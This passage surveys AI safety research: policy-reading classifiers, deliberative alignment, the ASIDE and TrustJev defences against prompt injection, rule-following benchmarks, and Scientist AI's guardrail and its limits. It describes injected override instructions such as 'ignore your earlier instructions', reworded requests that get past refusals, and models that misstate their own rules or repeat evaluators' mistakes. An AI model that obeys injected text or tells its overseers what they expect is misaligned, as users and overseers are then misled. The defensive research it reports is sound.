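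These findings are compatible with the results with educational code, because Betley and colleagues measured malicious behaviour on other subjects, while Enkhbayar measured only whether the model repeated the insecure code. The position of the framing may also matter. Inoculation puts the framing in the request, so the model learns to produce the code when someone asks for it. In Enkhbayar's experiment, the warning was part of the output, so the model learned to write the warning and the code together. Developers who want to teach a model to recognise bad code could therefore put the code in the user's message and train the model to reply with a criticism or a secure version.

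## Policies supplied as a separate input

Further training can change any rule stored in a model's weights. Some developers therefore keep the rules outside the weights, in a text called a policy that they give the model with each case. They can edit the policy without retraining the model, and an auditor can read it. But the model still has to learn how to apply written rules, and that skill is stored in its weights.

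### Classifiers that read their rules

Companies use classifiers to check what people ask a chat model and what it answers. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the traditional method. A company writes a policy, labels thousands of examples according to it, and trains the classifier on the labels. The classifier never receives the policy, so it has to infer the boundary from what the examples on each side have in common. If the company changes its policy, it must retrain the classifier.

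The gpt-oss-safeguard models, which anyone can download, take a policy and the content to judge as two inputs. They reason about how the policy applies and then give a verdict. A gaming forum could supply a rule about posts that discuss cheating, and replace it the next day. OpenAI trained the internal tool behind the models to do this by rewarding it for matching human experts' judgements. The company also published rules for protecting teenagers as ready-made prompts in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026). *AdaGuard* (2026), which presents a similar classifier, describes the policy as the criteria for a judgement and the conversation as the evidence.

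OpenAI reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples, though less flexible, can still be more accurate than models that read the policy as an input, and they need much less computing power. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) suggests that policies work best at 400 to 600 tokens, or about a page, although the models can handle around 10,000. Adding more policies to the same prompt slightly lowers accuracy, so a company with a long rulebook may need to shorten it or split it up.

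### Training the policy text into the weights

Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI uses for its main reasoning models, also starts from a written policy but does not keep it as a separate input. As Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) explain in *Compliance2LoRA*, developers first put the policy in the prompt and collect a model's reasoning about how it applies to various requests. They then train the model to produce the same reasoning without the policy in the prompt. The trained model has to recall the relevant rules from its weights.

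Pathmanathan and Huang compared this method with leaving the policy in the prompt. They also tested their own method, in which a second network converts a chosen set of policies into small adjustments to the model's weights. The table shows results for a reasoning model with 7 billion weights.

| Method | Safe answers | Average tokens per request |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 80% | not reported |
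| Policy in the prompt | 94% | 2,082 |
| Deliberative alignment | 97% | 633 |
| Weight adjustments generated from the policy | 98% | 577 |

Deliberative alignment took less compute to run than a long prompt and was somewhat safer, although in a smaller model the prompt scored higher on safety, 88% to 85%. A developer who wants to switch ten policies on and off separately would need 2¹⁰ = 1,024 deliberatively aligned models, one for each combination, but only one model with the generated adjustments.

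Switching off a policy did not always change the model's behaviour. Without the policy on sexual content, the model mentioned that policy less in its reasoning, but its answers stayed safe because its original training had already taught it to refuse such requests. Someone who read only the active policies would therefore miss some of the model's rules. Unsafe behaviour can also persist from earlier training, and *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes such behaviour in deliberatively aligned models to the base model.

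An auditor of a model trained this way also needs the policy that its developers used. *STAR-1* (2025) reports that earlier studies of deliberative alignment had not provided one, so it bases its own policies for eight categories of harm on usage policies published by leading AI companies.

### Marking text as instructions or data

Even when developers supply the policy separately, a language model usually receives it and the evidence as one sequence of tokens. The model may therefore follow instructions that an attacker has put in a document or email, such as "ignore your earlier instructions". This is called prompt injection.

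Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, changed how models receive the two kinds of text. A language model first converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that is normally the same wherever the token appears. ASIDE leaves the embeddings of instructions alone, but takes the numbers in each data embedding two at a time and rotates each pair by 90 degrees:

(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄, …) → (−x₂, x₁, −x₄, x₃, …)

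For example, a 90-degree rotation turns (3, 1) into (−1, 3). Multiplying matching entries and adding the products gives 3 × (−1) + 1 × 3 = 0, so the two versions of a word are orthogonal. The application decides which text counts as data, and nothing written in an email can change that label.

The researchers trained six models on about 52,000 ordinary instructions, with no examples of attacks. To measure separation, they inserted an unrelated instruction into either the instructions or the data. A model scores well if it carries out the inserted instruction when it is in the instructions but not when it is in the data. For comparison, they trained standard versions of the same models, using special markers and a prompt to show which text was data. They measured usefulness by how often a model carried out the instructions in this test.

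| Model | Separation, standard | Separation, ASIDE | Usefulness, standard | Usefulness, ASIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 68.7% | 81.0% | 38.8% | 39.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | 67.3% | 80.9% | 60.3% | 61.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 41.8% | 64.1% | 71.7% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 45.3% | 71.4% | 58.9% | 66.3% |

The other two models scored lower on usefulness. Mistral 7B had the largest gain in separation, 44.1 percentage points, but its usefulness fell from 45.0% to 25.3%. Zverev and colleagues suspect a flaw in the measure, because Mistral did slightly better on a second test, in which GPT-4 compared Mistral's answers with an older model's. Llama 3.1 8B reached 83.1% separation, but its usefulness fell from 70.3% to 63.0%. Its score on the second test also fell, from 89.3% to 86.6%, so its loss of usefulness is probably real.

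Tests on Qwen3 8B also covered eight angles, from 22.5 to 180 degrees. Separation rose steadily to 71.4% at 90 degrees and fell at larger angles.

Later layers could still mix the two kinds of embedding, but in Llama 3.1 8B, a probe distinguished instructions from data perfectly at the first layer and nearly as well at later ones. When Zverev and colleagues gave an injected command the embeddings of an instruction, the model obeyed it almost twice as often, so the rotation affects behaviour.

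But the models still have to learn what to do with the label. In one set of tests with commands hidden in text, ASIDE reduced the average success rate of attacks from 14.7% to 4.9%. In another, the rate fell only from 45.6% to 28.1%. ASIDE did not help on a benchmark where users tried to persuade the models to break simple rules.

### Limiting how much evidence can change

ASIDE labels the evidence but sets no limit on its influence. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TrustJev*, added such a limit to a small model that chooses between options supplied by an application. The model makes each decision in three steps:

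1. It gives each option k a score aₖ, using only the policy and the options.
2. It sets a budget β, again using only the policy and the options.
3. It reads the evidence and raises or lowers each score by an amount rₖ, which can be at most β in either direction.

final score of option k = aₖ + rₖ, where −β ≤ rₖ ≤ β

The option with the highest final score wins. The network blocks every connection through which the evidence could affect the first two steps, much as a cut posterior leaves out suspect data. The evidence can lower the leading option's score by at most β and raise a rival's by at most β, so it cannot change the choice if the policy gives an option a lead of more than 2β.

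The difference between two options' final scores is the log-odds the model gives one over the other. Unlike with a soft prior, the total effect of the evidence is limited. With β = 2, an email can multiply the odds by at most e⁴, or about 55, however long or persuasive it is.

Xu and colleagues illustrate the design with refunds. The policy allows automatic refunds of a service fee up to $5 and requires manual review for larger amounts. The model reads a customer's email and chooses "Approve" or "Review". Suppose the administrator temporarily replaces this policy with one that sends every request to review. The policy now determines the answer, and the model can give Review a lead of 5 with a budget of 2. Even the most effective email leaves Review ahead by 3 to 2.

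Under the normal policy, the answer depends on the amount in the email. If the model kept the same scores, it would send even a $3 refund to review, and no email could change that. It therefore has to start without favoring either answer, with a budget large enough for the amount to determine the result. The scores in the table are invented and list Approve first and Review second.

| Policy | Email | Policy scores | β | Effect of email | Final scores |
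|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything | Demands approval | 0, 5 | 2 | +2, −2 | 2, 3: Review |
| $5 limit | Asks for $3 | 0, 0 | 4 | +3, −3 | 3, −3: Approve |
| $5 limit | Asks for $200 | 0, 0 | 4 | −3, +3 | −3, 3: Review |
| $5 limit | Asks for $200 and says to skip the checks; attack fails | 0, 0 | 4 | −2, +2 | −2, 2: Review |
| $5 limit | Same email; attack succeeds | 0, 0 | 4 | +1, −1 | 1, −1: Approve |

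Both outcomes in the last two rows stay within the budget, so the model's training has to determine which one occurs. TrustJev thus separates authority from information. An email cannot change the rule or the budget, but it has to supply the facts, and an attacker can also send email. The design also does not protect against false information, such as an amount that a customer has understated.

Xu and colleagues trained the model on related cases to teach it which parts of an email matter. Adding an instruction to the email should not change the answer, but changing the amount may. A sentence that overrides the rule should count only if it appears in the policy, not in the email. The researchers also trained the policy scores to stay close together when the answer depends on facts.

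When the policy alone settled the answer, the model always put the correct option ahead by more than 2β. When the answer depended on facts, the lead never reached 2β, so the mathematical guarantee covered none of these cases. The model still answered more than 99% of them correctly under attack, though this came from its training, not the guarantee. In the guaranteed cases, an application could get the same protection by withholding the evidence, if the evidence were known in advance to be irrelevant. TrustJev's advantage is that it determines from the policy whether the evidence is relevant.

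### How well the limit works

Xu and colleagues compared TrustJev with 14 alternatives on three datasets. Their main measure is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, one on ordinary inputs and one on attacked inputs, which is low if either accuracy is low. TrustJev beat the best alternative by only 0.57 to 1.05 percentage points.

TrustJev's advantage was larger when an attacker could try repeatedly. In a separate test with 32 attacks on each case, TrustJev answered all 32 correctly for 95.77% of cases, compared with 80.98% for the best alternative, an open decision model called Kev that the researchers had fine-tuned for the task. With only one attack per case, the gap was about 2 points.

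On the researchers' own benchmark, letting the evidence influence the policy scores lowered the main measure from 99.5% to 95.2%, and removing the budget lowered it to 97.2%. Isolating the policy scores from the evidence mainly helped the model resist injected instructions and had almost no effect on how well it responded to changed facts.

These results come from a model with 0.6 billion weights that chose between two or three options. The 32 attacks were fixed in advance, whereas a real attacker could adapt to the model's answers. The benchmark also contained few ambiguous policies and few cases with missing facts. On attacks that people wrote for an online game, TrustJev gave the wrong answer about 11% of the time.

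### Policies with many rules

Real policies often contain exceptions, conditions and unfamiliar terms. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SafePyramid*, tested whether models can apply such policies to 1,000 conversations between a user and a chatbot. Each conversation came with three policies:

- The first had about 16 independent rules.
- The second had about 29 rules, including exceptions and conditions. For example, a rule might require the chatbot to say that it is not giving legal advice, while an exception replaces this with a stricter requirement if the user faces a deadline.
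- The third had about 33 rules, written in the terms of a fictional system so that models could not rely on familiar ideas about safety.

The models had to list exactly the rules that the conversation violated, usually about six.

| Model | Independent rules | Exceptions and conditions | Unfamiliar terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
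| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

An exact match requires a model to judge every rule correctly, so longer policies offer more chances for error. If a model judged each rule correctly 96% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get an exact match on 52% of policies with 16 rules, 31% with 29 rules and 26% with 33. GPT-5.5's first two results are close to the first two of these figures, so the extra length could explain most of the decline between them. Its third result is only half the predicted figure, which suggests that unfamiliar terms caused difficulty beyond the effect of length.

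gpt-oss-safeguard-120b scored 2.0% on the second kind of policy, which is too low for length to explain. A model that judged 94% of rules correctly would roughly match its score on the first kind, but would still score 17% on the second. When Zhang and colleagues asked about one rule at a time and supplied only the relevant parts of the policy, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b's score on the second kind rose to 42.3%. The model could often apply an exception that someone had already found, but had trouble finding and combining the relevant rules itself.

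In some errors, GPT-5.5 misread the evidence, treating a claim that the chatbot had only quoted or denied as one the chatbot had endorsed. In others, it applied an exception because one phrase seemed to match, even though the rest of the conversation ruled the exception out. Giving GPT-5.5 more time to reason helped little with independent rules but raised a more lenient score by 14.5 points on policies with unfamiliar terms.

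### Asking a model for its own rules

If developers have trained rules into a model's weights, an auditor could ask the model to write them down. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (Mittal, 2026) tests whether such descriptions are accurate. For each of 45 categories of harm, Mittal asked four models when they refuse, when they comply, and whether the wording of a request matters. A judge model sorted the answers into types, such as absolute refusals and refusals with exceptions. Mittal then gave the models harmful requests in new conversations and measured how often their behaviour matched their stated rules.

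| Model | Categories with an absolute refusal | Categories with no usable rule | Consistency with stated rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | 0% | 0.55 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 76% | 0% | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80% | 0% | 0.25 |
| o4-mini | 44% | 29% | 0.80 |

Most violations occurred when a model claimed it would always refuse and then complied. GPT-4.1 refused 67% of the original requests but only 23% of versions reworded with dialect, misspellings, other languages or similar changes. The four models stated the same type of rule in only 11% of categories.

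A mismatch sometimes means that the model described its rules wrongly, not that it behaved badly. DeepSeek said it would refuse all requests related to religious proselytising, but wrote a Facebook post promoting Hinduism. The post seems harmless, so the error was in DeepSeek's account of its rules. Mittal may have encouraged such errors by pressing models for precise commitments.

The score for o4-mini is also hard to interpret. Its unusable answers included "I'm sorry, but I can't share that", a refusal to disclose a rule, which doesn't show that the model lacked one. Mittal left unusable answers out of the score, and counting them as failures would lower it from 0.80 to 0.57. DeepSeek was both the judge and one of the models tested, which is another weakness, although a second judge, GPT-4o, agreed with 87% of its classifications.

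### What a separate policy lets an auditor test

With a written policy, an auditor does not have to rely on the model's description of its rules. The auditor can also change the rule while keeping the evidence the same, which is a direct version of the test of separate change. If the new rule permits what the old one prohibited, the verdict should change.

Many classifiers give the same answer whether or not they are given the relevant rule. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company that keeps personal data for 400 days under a rule that requires deletion within 90. A classifier correctly reports a violation, but it still reports one if the researchers remove the rule or replace it with an unrelated one. Sadhu and colleagues call this "rule blindness" and found it in all the fast classifiers they tested.

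Some of those classifiers have fixed categories of harm and never receive the rule. Latent Policy Guard, which does receive it, identified the relevant clause 91–95% of the time but hardly ever changed its verdict when the researchers replaced that clause with a permissive one. This matters for gpt-oss-safeguard, whose user guide recommends asking for rule citations and a short explanation. These help an auditor find the rule, but a correct citation does not prove that the rule determined the verdict.

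Step-by-step reasoning avoided rule blindness in Sadhu and colleagues' tests, and *LPG* (2026) also reports that reasoning helps. Its test removed only the rules that a conversation had violated, so that the correct verdict became "safe". The general-purpose model Qwen3-4B changed its verdict 64% of the time, or 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a model trained to apply written policies, changed its verdict only 36% of the time. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) describes the same failure with images, where several systems gave the same decision whether the policy allowed an image or blocked it.

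Ordinary accuracy scores can hide this problem. Sadhu and colleagues found that a word-counting model that never saw the policy could predict the labels well in four of seven public benchmarks, including SafePyramid. A high score on such a benchmark therefore doesn't show that a classifier used the rules, but low scores, like those of gpt-oss-safeguard on the harder SafePyramid policies, are still evidence of a problem.

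Further training can't change the wording of a policy kept as text, but it can change how the model interprets that policy. Howe and Carroll found that models can learn from rewards to reinterpret written principles that conflict with their learned behavior. After any retraining, an auditor would need to repeat the tests with changed rules and changed facts, even if nobody had edited the policy.

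## A predictor trained to have no goals

A written policy is only as reliable as the model that applies it, and developers usually train that model by rewarding answers that people like. Scientist AI is a proposed system meant to avoid this problem. Its learned part would only estimate what is true, and ordinary code outside it would contain every rule for acting on the estimates. LawZero, a nonprofit that computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in Montreal in 2025, is developing the system. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, so the case for the design currently rests more on mathematics and argument than on experiments.

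Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that today's models pick up unintended goals by imitating text whose human writers had goals and by earning rewards for the effect of their answers on people. They propose instead a predictor that takes a statement and any context and returns the probability that the statement is true. They would train it from scratch instead of starting from a language model.

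### Separating claims from facts

The first step, called contextualization, rewrites the training data. Software sorts every record into one of two kinds. A factual record contains a direct measurement, the output of a program, or a proven statement. Everything else becomes a "communication act", which records who said what, where and when. A communication act can be true even when the claim it reports is false. For example, one might state that the Flat Earth Society's website claimed in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward.

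The predictor can then treat a claim as evidence and weigh it by its source. Suppose the prior probability that a supplement cures colds is 10%, and a website claims that it does. If the website would make this claim 90% of the time when it was true and 60% of the time when it was false, the likelihood ratio is 1.5, and the probability rises to 14%. A careful trial then finds no effect, a result 20 times as likely if the supplement does not work, so the probability falls to 0.8%.

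If the software had wrongly filed the website's claim as a fact, the claim's probability would be 1 and the trial could not lower it. The predictor would have to explain the trial's result some other way, perhaps by concluding that the researchers had made a mistake. Sorting errors therefore act like hard priors, which is a good reason to follow Bengio and colleagues' recommendation to file doubtful records as communication acts.

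### Estimating what nobody has observed

The predictor starts from a prior over causal models, which are programs that describe how events cause one another. Bengio and colleagues suggest a prior that favours short programs but gives every program some probability, in line with Cromwell's rule. Conditioning this prior on the rewritten dataset gives a posterior. The training objective measures error and reaches zero only when all the predictor's answers match that posterior. Nobody can calculate the posterior exactly, so a neural network approximates it.

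No record directly shows whether the supplement works. To make the predictor estimate facts like this, the design adds a second component, the Explainer, which proposes statements that might explain a record. If the record contains a claim, one of the proposals must be that the claim is true. The predictor gives each proposal a probability, and training adjusts these probabilities according to how well the explanations account for the data.

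The same method can improve an answer after training. Suppose someone asks whether the next trial of the supplement will succeed. The Explainer proposes "the supplement works", and the predictor gives this a probability of 1%. If a trial would succeed 80% of the time when the supplement worked and 5% of the time when it did not, then

probability of success = 0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.05 = 5.8%

A user can inspect the proposed explanation as well as the final number.

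Scientist AI thus has separate names for a claim and for people's assertion of it, so a user can ask about either. Bengio and colleagues expect facts to be the more useful explanations, because one fact can account for many claims, measurements and translations. They present this as an assumption that developers should test.

### What training must not reward

Even an accurate predictor could have a reason to change the world. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a Brazilian footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then plays badly to make the prediction come true. A predictor might learn to do something similar if training rewarded it for the accuracy of forecasts it could influence.

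Consequence invariance is the requirement that training never favour a predictor because of what its answers cause. It applies to the objective, the weight updates, and the choice between saved versions. Developers could not, for instance, release several versions and keep the one whose forecasts turned out best. They can still train the predictor to answer questions about consequences, including those of its own answers, because training scores it against the posterior, not against what later happens. The dataset is also fixed in advance, so the predictor does not choose what it observes, unlike the agents that learned to cross a grid.

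Bengio and colleagues also define the requirement mathematically. If the prior treats two futures as equally likely mirror images, swapping them must not affect training. In their example, a number moves one step left or right at a time, and each published forecast affects the direction. To steer the number to +5 from any position, a predictor would have to push it right at both +3 and −3. The symmetry rules this out because it requires opposite pushes at those two points. It would still allow steering towards 0, which is its own mirror image, so the protection depends on which futures the prior treats as equivalent.

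Some forecasts come true because they are published, so accuracy alone cannot determine which one to publish. Suppose publishing a 5% chance of a bank failure would keep customers calm and make 5% correct, while publishing 90% would cause a panic and make 90% correct. The design leaves this choice to the outside code, which might select the less harmful forecast. Reducing harm is a goal, but programmers have written it down where an auditor can read it.

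### A rule in outside code

The outside code also decides whether to release an answer at all. Designers first describe a harmful event in words. The code then asks the predictor how likely that event is if the system releases the answer, and how likely it is if the system withholds it:

increase in risk = log-odds of harm if released − log-odds of harm if withheld

If releasing an answer would raise the log odds of harm by a chosen threshold or more, the system returns "noprediction" instead of a number. Suppose the odds of harm are 1 to 100 if the answer is released and 1 to 10,000 if it isn't. Release multiplies the odds by 100, which raises their natural logarithm by 4.6, so with a threshold of 3 the system withholds the answer.

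| Odds of harm if withheld | Odds of harm if released | Increase in log-odds | Result with a threshold of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10,000 | 1 to 100 | 4.6 | Withheld |
| 1 to 10,000 | 1 to 1,000 | 2.3 | Released |
| 1 to 9 | 1 to 1 | 2.2 | Released |

The last row shows a weakness of measuring risk this way. The system releases the answer even though it raises the probability of harm from 10% to 50%, because the odds grow only ninefold. A threshold of 2 would block it, but would also block the much less dangerous answer in the second row. Designers might therefore want a separate limit on the probability itself.

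In Smolin and Wilder's notation, the predictor estimates z, the probability of harm, and the code contains τ, the threshold. Designers can change the threshold and new evidence can change an estimate, and neither change affects the other value. Further training could make the estimates worse, but it cannot erase the threshold.

The separation is incomplete because the predictor has to interpret the description of the harmful event. Bengio and colleagues also require training to include enough questions about that event, so the rule influences which questions the predictor is trained on, but not which answers count as correct.

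LawZero illustrates the rule with a user who asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor puts the chance at 55% and estimates a 30% chance that releasing this number would lead to harm, so the system withholds it. But if the system gives low probabilities for recipes that fail and "noprediction" for one that works, a user could work out which recipe to try. The calculation assumes that withholding an answer is the safe option, which designers would have to check for each use.

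### The safety theorem and its assumptions

A perfect copy of the posterior would have no hidden aims, but real training produces imperfect copies. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it with the guardrail would raise the log-odds of the harmful event by more than a set limit, compared with never answering. They group predictors by their error on the training objective and prove that, at any point in training,

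chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of predictors that are dangerous at any given level of error before training, when weights are random. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

The proof is short, but showing that both numbers are small is harder. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. In their example, the predictor screens a mental-health chatbot's messages, and harming 100 users might require it to miss the danger in 100 messages to each of them. If each of these 10,000 mistakes had an independent 1% probability, the probability of making all of them would be 10 to the power of −20,000.

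They offer this figure only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume that the mistakes are independent. But one flaw could cause all 10,000 mistakes. If one predictor in a thousand underestimated every slow-acting harm, R would be at least one in a thousand at some level of error, however many messages the harm required. Large networks can have such shared causes, as the "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o showed. Bengio and colleagues expect a systematic flaw to produce contradictions that training would penalise. They acknowledge that dangerous predictors could be much more common if the relevant mistakes barely affect the training objective.

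The argument for a small C is that training never rewards harmful consequences, so it could favour dangerous predictors only by accident. Nobody can calculate C or R directly. Researchers could refute the claim that R is small by finding many dangerous predictors with similar error, but failing to find them would not prove that R is small.

The safety case also assumes that a perfect posterior with the guardrail would be safe over a whole period of use. Checking each answer separately does not guarantee this. If two answers each add 2.5 to the log-odds of harm, a guardrail with a threshold of 3 would allow both, but if their effects add up, the total increase is 5, which multiplies the odds by about 150.

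Several other questions remain open:

- **Rewriting the sources.** Bengio and colleagues specify what the rewritten data should look like but give no finished algorithm for producing it. A program that does this well would need to understand a great deal about the text.
- **The standard of safety.** The theorem judges harm by the posterior, not by the truth. If the data contain no sign that a new chemical is poisonous, a perfect predictor would see little risk in explaining how to make it, and the theorem would count the release as safe.
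- **The prior.** A prior that underrates some kind of harm will produce a posterior that does the same until enough evidence corrects it. The analysis assumes that nobody has rigged the prior or the data.

The theorem does not cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes, or agents that developers build around the predictor. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) therefore describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not as an absolute guarantee.

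A different objection, from a commenter on the LessWrong post *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* about an earlier version of the proposal, is that a powerful predictor will probably form hypotheses about itself, and errors in its world model could then act like persistent goals even if it has no hidden aims. The theorem allows for this because it defines a dangerous predictor by its effects, not its motives. But such errors would be another reason R might be larger than expected.

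### Honesty and truthfulness

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, ask whether any training method can guarantee that a system reports what it believes. They call an answer truthful if it is true, and honest if it is what the system considers most likely. They illustrate the difference with a football referee who relies on linesmen to judge whether a player is offside. If the linesmen are right 99% of the time and the referee repeats one of their mistakes, the call is honest but not truthful. A referee who overrules accurate linesmen in the mistaken belief that they have taken bribes also makes an honest mistake.

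Developers cannot usually observe a system's beliefs, so they reward answers that seem true. This can work well where they can check the answers. Friedl and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system with enough information is truthful exactly when it is honest. The difficulty is how the system will answer questions developers cannot check.

### The impossibility theorem

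The main example is an AI weather reporter. It receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind, and answers questions about the weather. The developers see the same measurements. Neither they nor the system can directly observe whether the sun was shining, but the system may be better at inferring it. An evaluator, who may be one of the developers, rewards each answer that matches the evaluator's own best guess.

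The system could learn to report its own best guess, or it could become an "evaluation simulator", which predicts what the evaluator will think. The days in this table are invented.

| Day | Actual weather | Evaluator's guess | Honest system | Evaluation simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training: warm and dry | Sunny | Sunny | Sunny | Sunny |
| Training: cool and wet | Cloudy | Cloudy | Cloudy | Cloudy |
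| After training: cold and dry | Sunny | Cloudy | Sunny | Cloudy |

The proof has four steps:

1. Define two goals, one of giving the answer that is most likely to be true and the other of giving the answer that the evaluator believes.
2. If the evaluator is always right during training, the same answers achieve both goals, so both lead to the same best response policies.
3. Take a system that pursues the second goal everywhere. It earns full reward in training, but gives a wrong answer on the first day that the evaluator is mistaken, even though its own model of the weather points to the right one.
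4. A training method that might produce any system with the best possible training behaviour might therefore produce this one.

A training method that is "indifferent" between equally capable systems, and whose feedback depends only on behaviour, therefore cannot guarantee an honest system, even if the feedback is perfect. The result resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that behaviour alone cannot reveal what an agent wants. It does not show that honest systems are impossible or even unlikely. It also would not apply to a method that reliably favoured honest systems for some other reason, such as their simplicity, because that method would not be indifferent.

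A second theorem covers evaluators who make mistakes during training. If the system can predict those mistakes, it gets more reward by repeating them. For example, an evaluator who marks every cold day as cloudy will reward the system for saying "cloudy" on cold, sunny days. Every system that performs as well as possible in training is then an evaluation simulator. This result may be more relevant in practice than the first, because human evaluators often make predictable mistakes.

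### Does Scientist AI escape the theorem?

Friedl and colleagues state that their results also apply to systems without goals, such as Scientist AI. Bengio and colleagues claim only a partial solution to the general problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described in 2021. Their design lets a user ask, for example, whether it was sunny separately from whether someone would say it was. The Explainer must also put its reasons into words, and training tests whether those reasons help predict the data.

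The theorem would still apply if the predictor reported probabilities instead of single answers. Statisticians have scoring rules that give a forecaster the best expected score for stating honest probabilities, but someone must observe the outcome to calculate the score, and nobody observed the sunshine.

The training objective offers a better way to avoid this problem. It reaches zero only when every answer matches the posterior, including answers about things that nobody has observed. The prior and the data determine the posterior, so developers would not need to know whether the sun was shining. A predictor that reported what the evaluator would think would have a higher error wherever this differed from the posterior. Training that fully minimised the objective would therefore favour the predictor that matched the posterior, so the theorem would not apply.

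Real training would not achieve this. Because nobody can calculate the full posterior, developers can check only whether a limited number of answers fit the data and one another. An honest predictor and an evaluation simulator might both pass these checks but give different answers to other questions, so training could again produce either one.

Inside the network, "the sun was shining" could also come to mean "an observer would report sunshine", since either meaning would explain most weather records. Bengio and colleagues argue that only the ordinary meaning fits all the paraphrases, translations and measurements in a large dataset, but this too is an assumption. Friedl and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the developers and the system understand each question the same way.

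The two groups also define honesty differently. Friedl and colleagues call an answer honest if it matches the system's own belief, while Bengio and colleagues require it to approximate the posterior and not be shaped by the answer's consequences. For example, a network might work out that a proof is valid while the predictor's answer remains uncertain. That answer would be dishonest by the first definition but not necessarily by the second. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio accepts that the system may withhold knowledge but maintains that it will not lie.

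The safety theorem and the impossibility theorem can both hold, because a predictor can be unlikely to be dangerous without being guaranteed to be honest. But the evaluation simulator is an example of the single flaw that could make R large. It would underestimate every harm that people tend to overlook, and these errors would all point in the same direction even without any plan to cause harm.

### What an auditor can learn from outputs

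An auditor who has the same information and makes the same mistakes as the training evaluator cannot tell an honest system from an evaluation simulator, no matter how many questions the auditor asks. The auditor needs questions that the evaluator would have got wrong and whose answers the auditor can check. For the weather reporter, the auditor could install a sunshine recorder at one station and look for days when the system's answers match the evaluator's mistakes. Researchers who tested censored Chinese models could similarly check the answers against public records.

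Such a test can expose a simulator, but passing it does not prove a system is honest. The system may have learned to predict what someone with a sunshine recorder would believe, and still give wrong answers about things no instrument measures.

Scientist AI would allow some additional tests. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking the predictor whether a claim is true and whether people make that claim, then repeating both questions in other words and languages. If the two answers always matched, even for popular myths, the predictor would probably be reporting opinion as fact. Different answers to the two questions would be encouraging, but a simulator could also produce them, since evaluators know that some popular beliefs are false.

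The impossibility theorem covers only training that depends on behaviour, so it does not rule out methods that use a network's activations. Friedl and colleagues suggest using such methods to provide feedback during training. An auditor could also look for separate internal representations of what is true and what an evaluator would believe, then change each to see which affects the answer. To interpret the result, the auditor would need some cases where the evaluator is known to be wrong.
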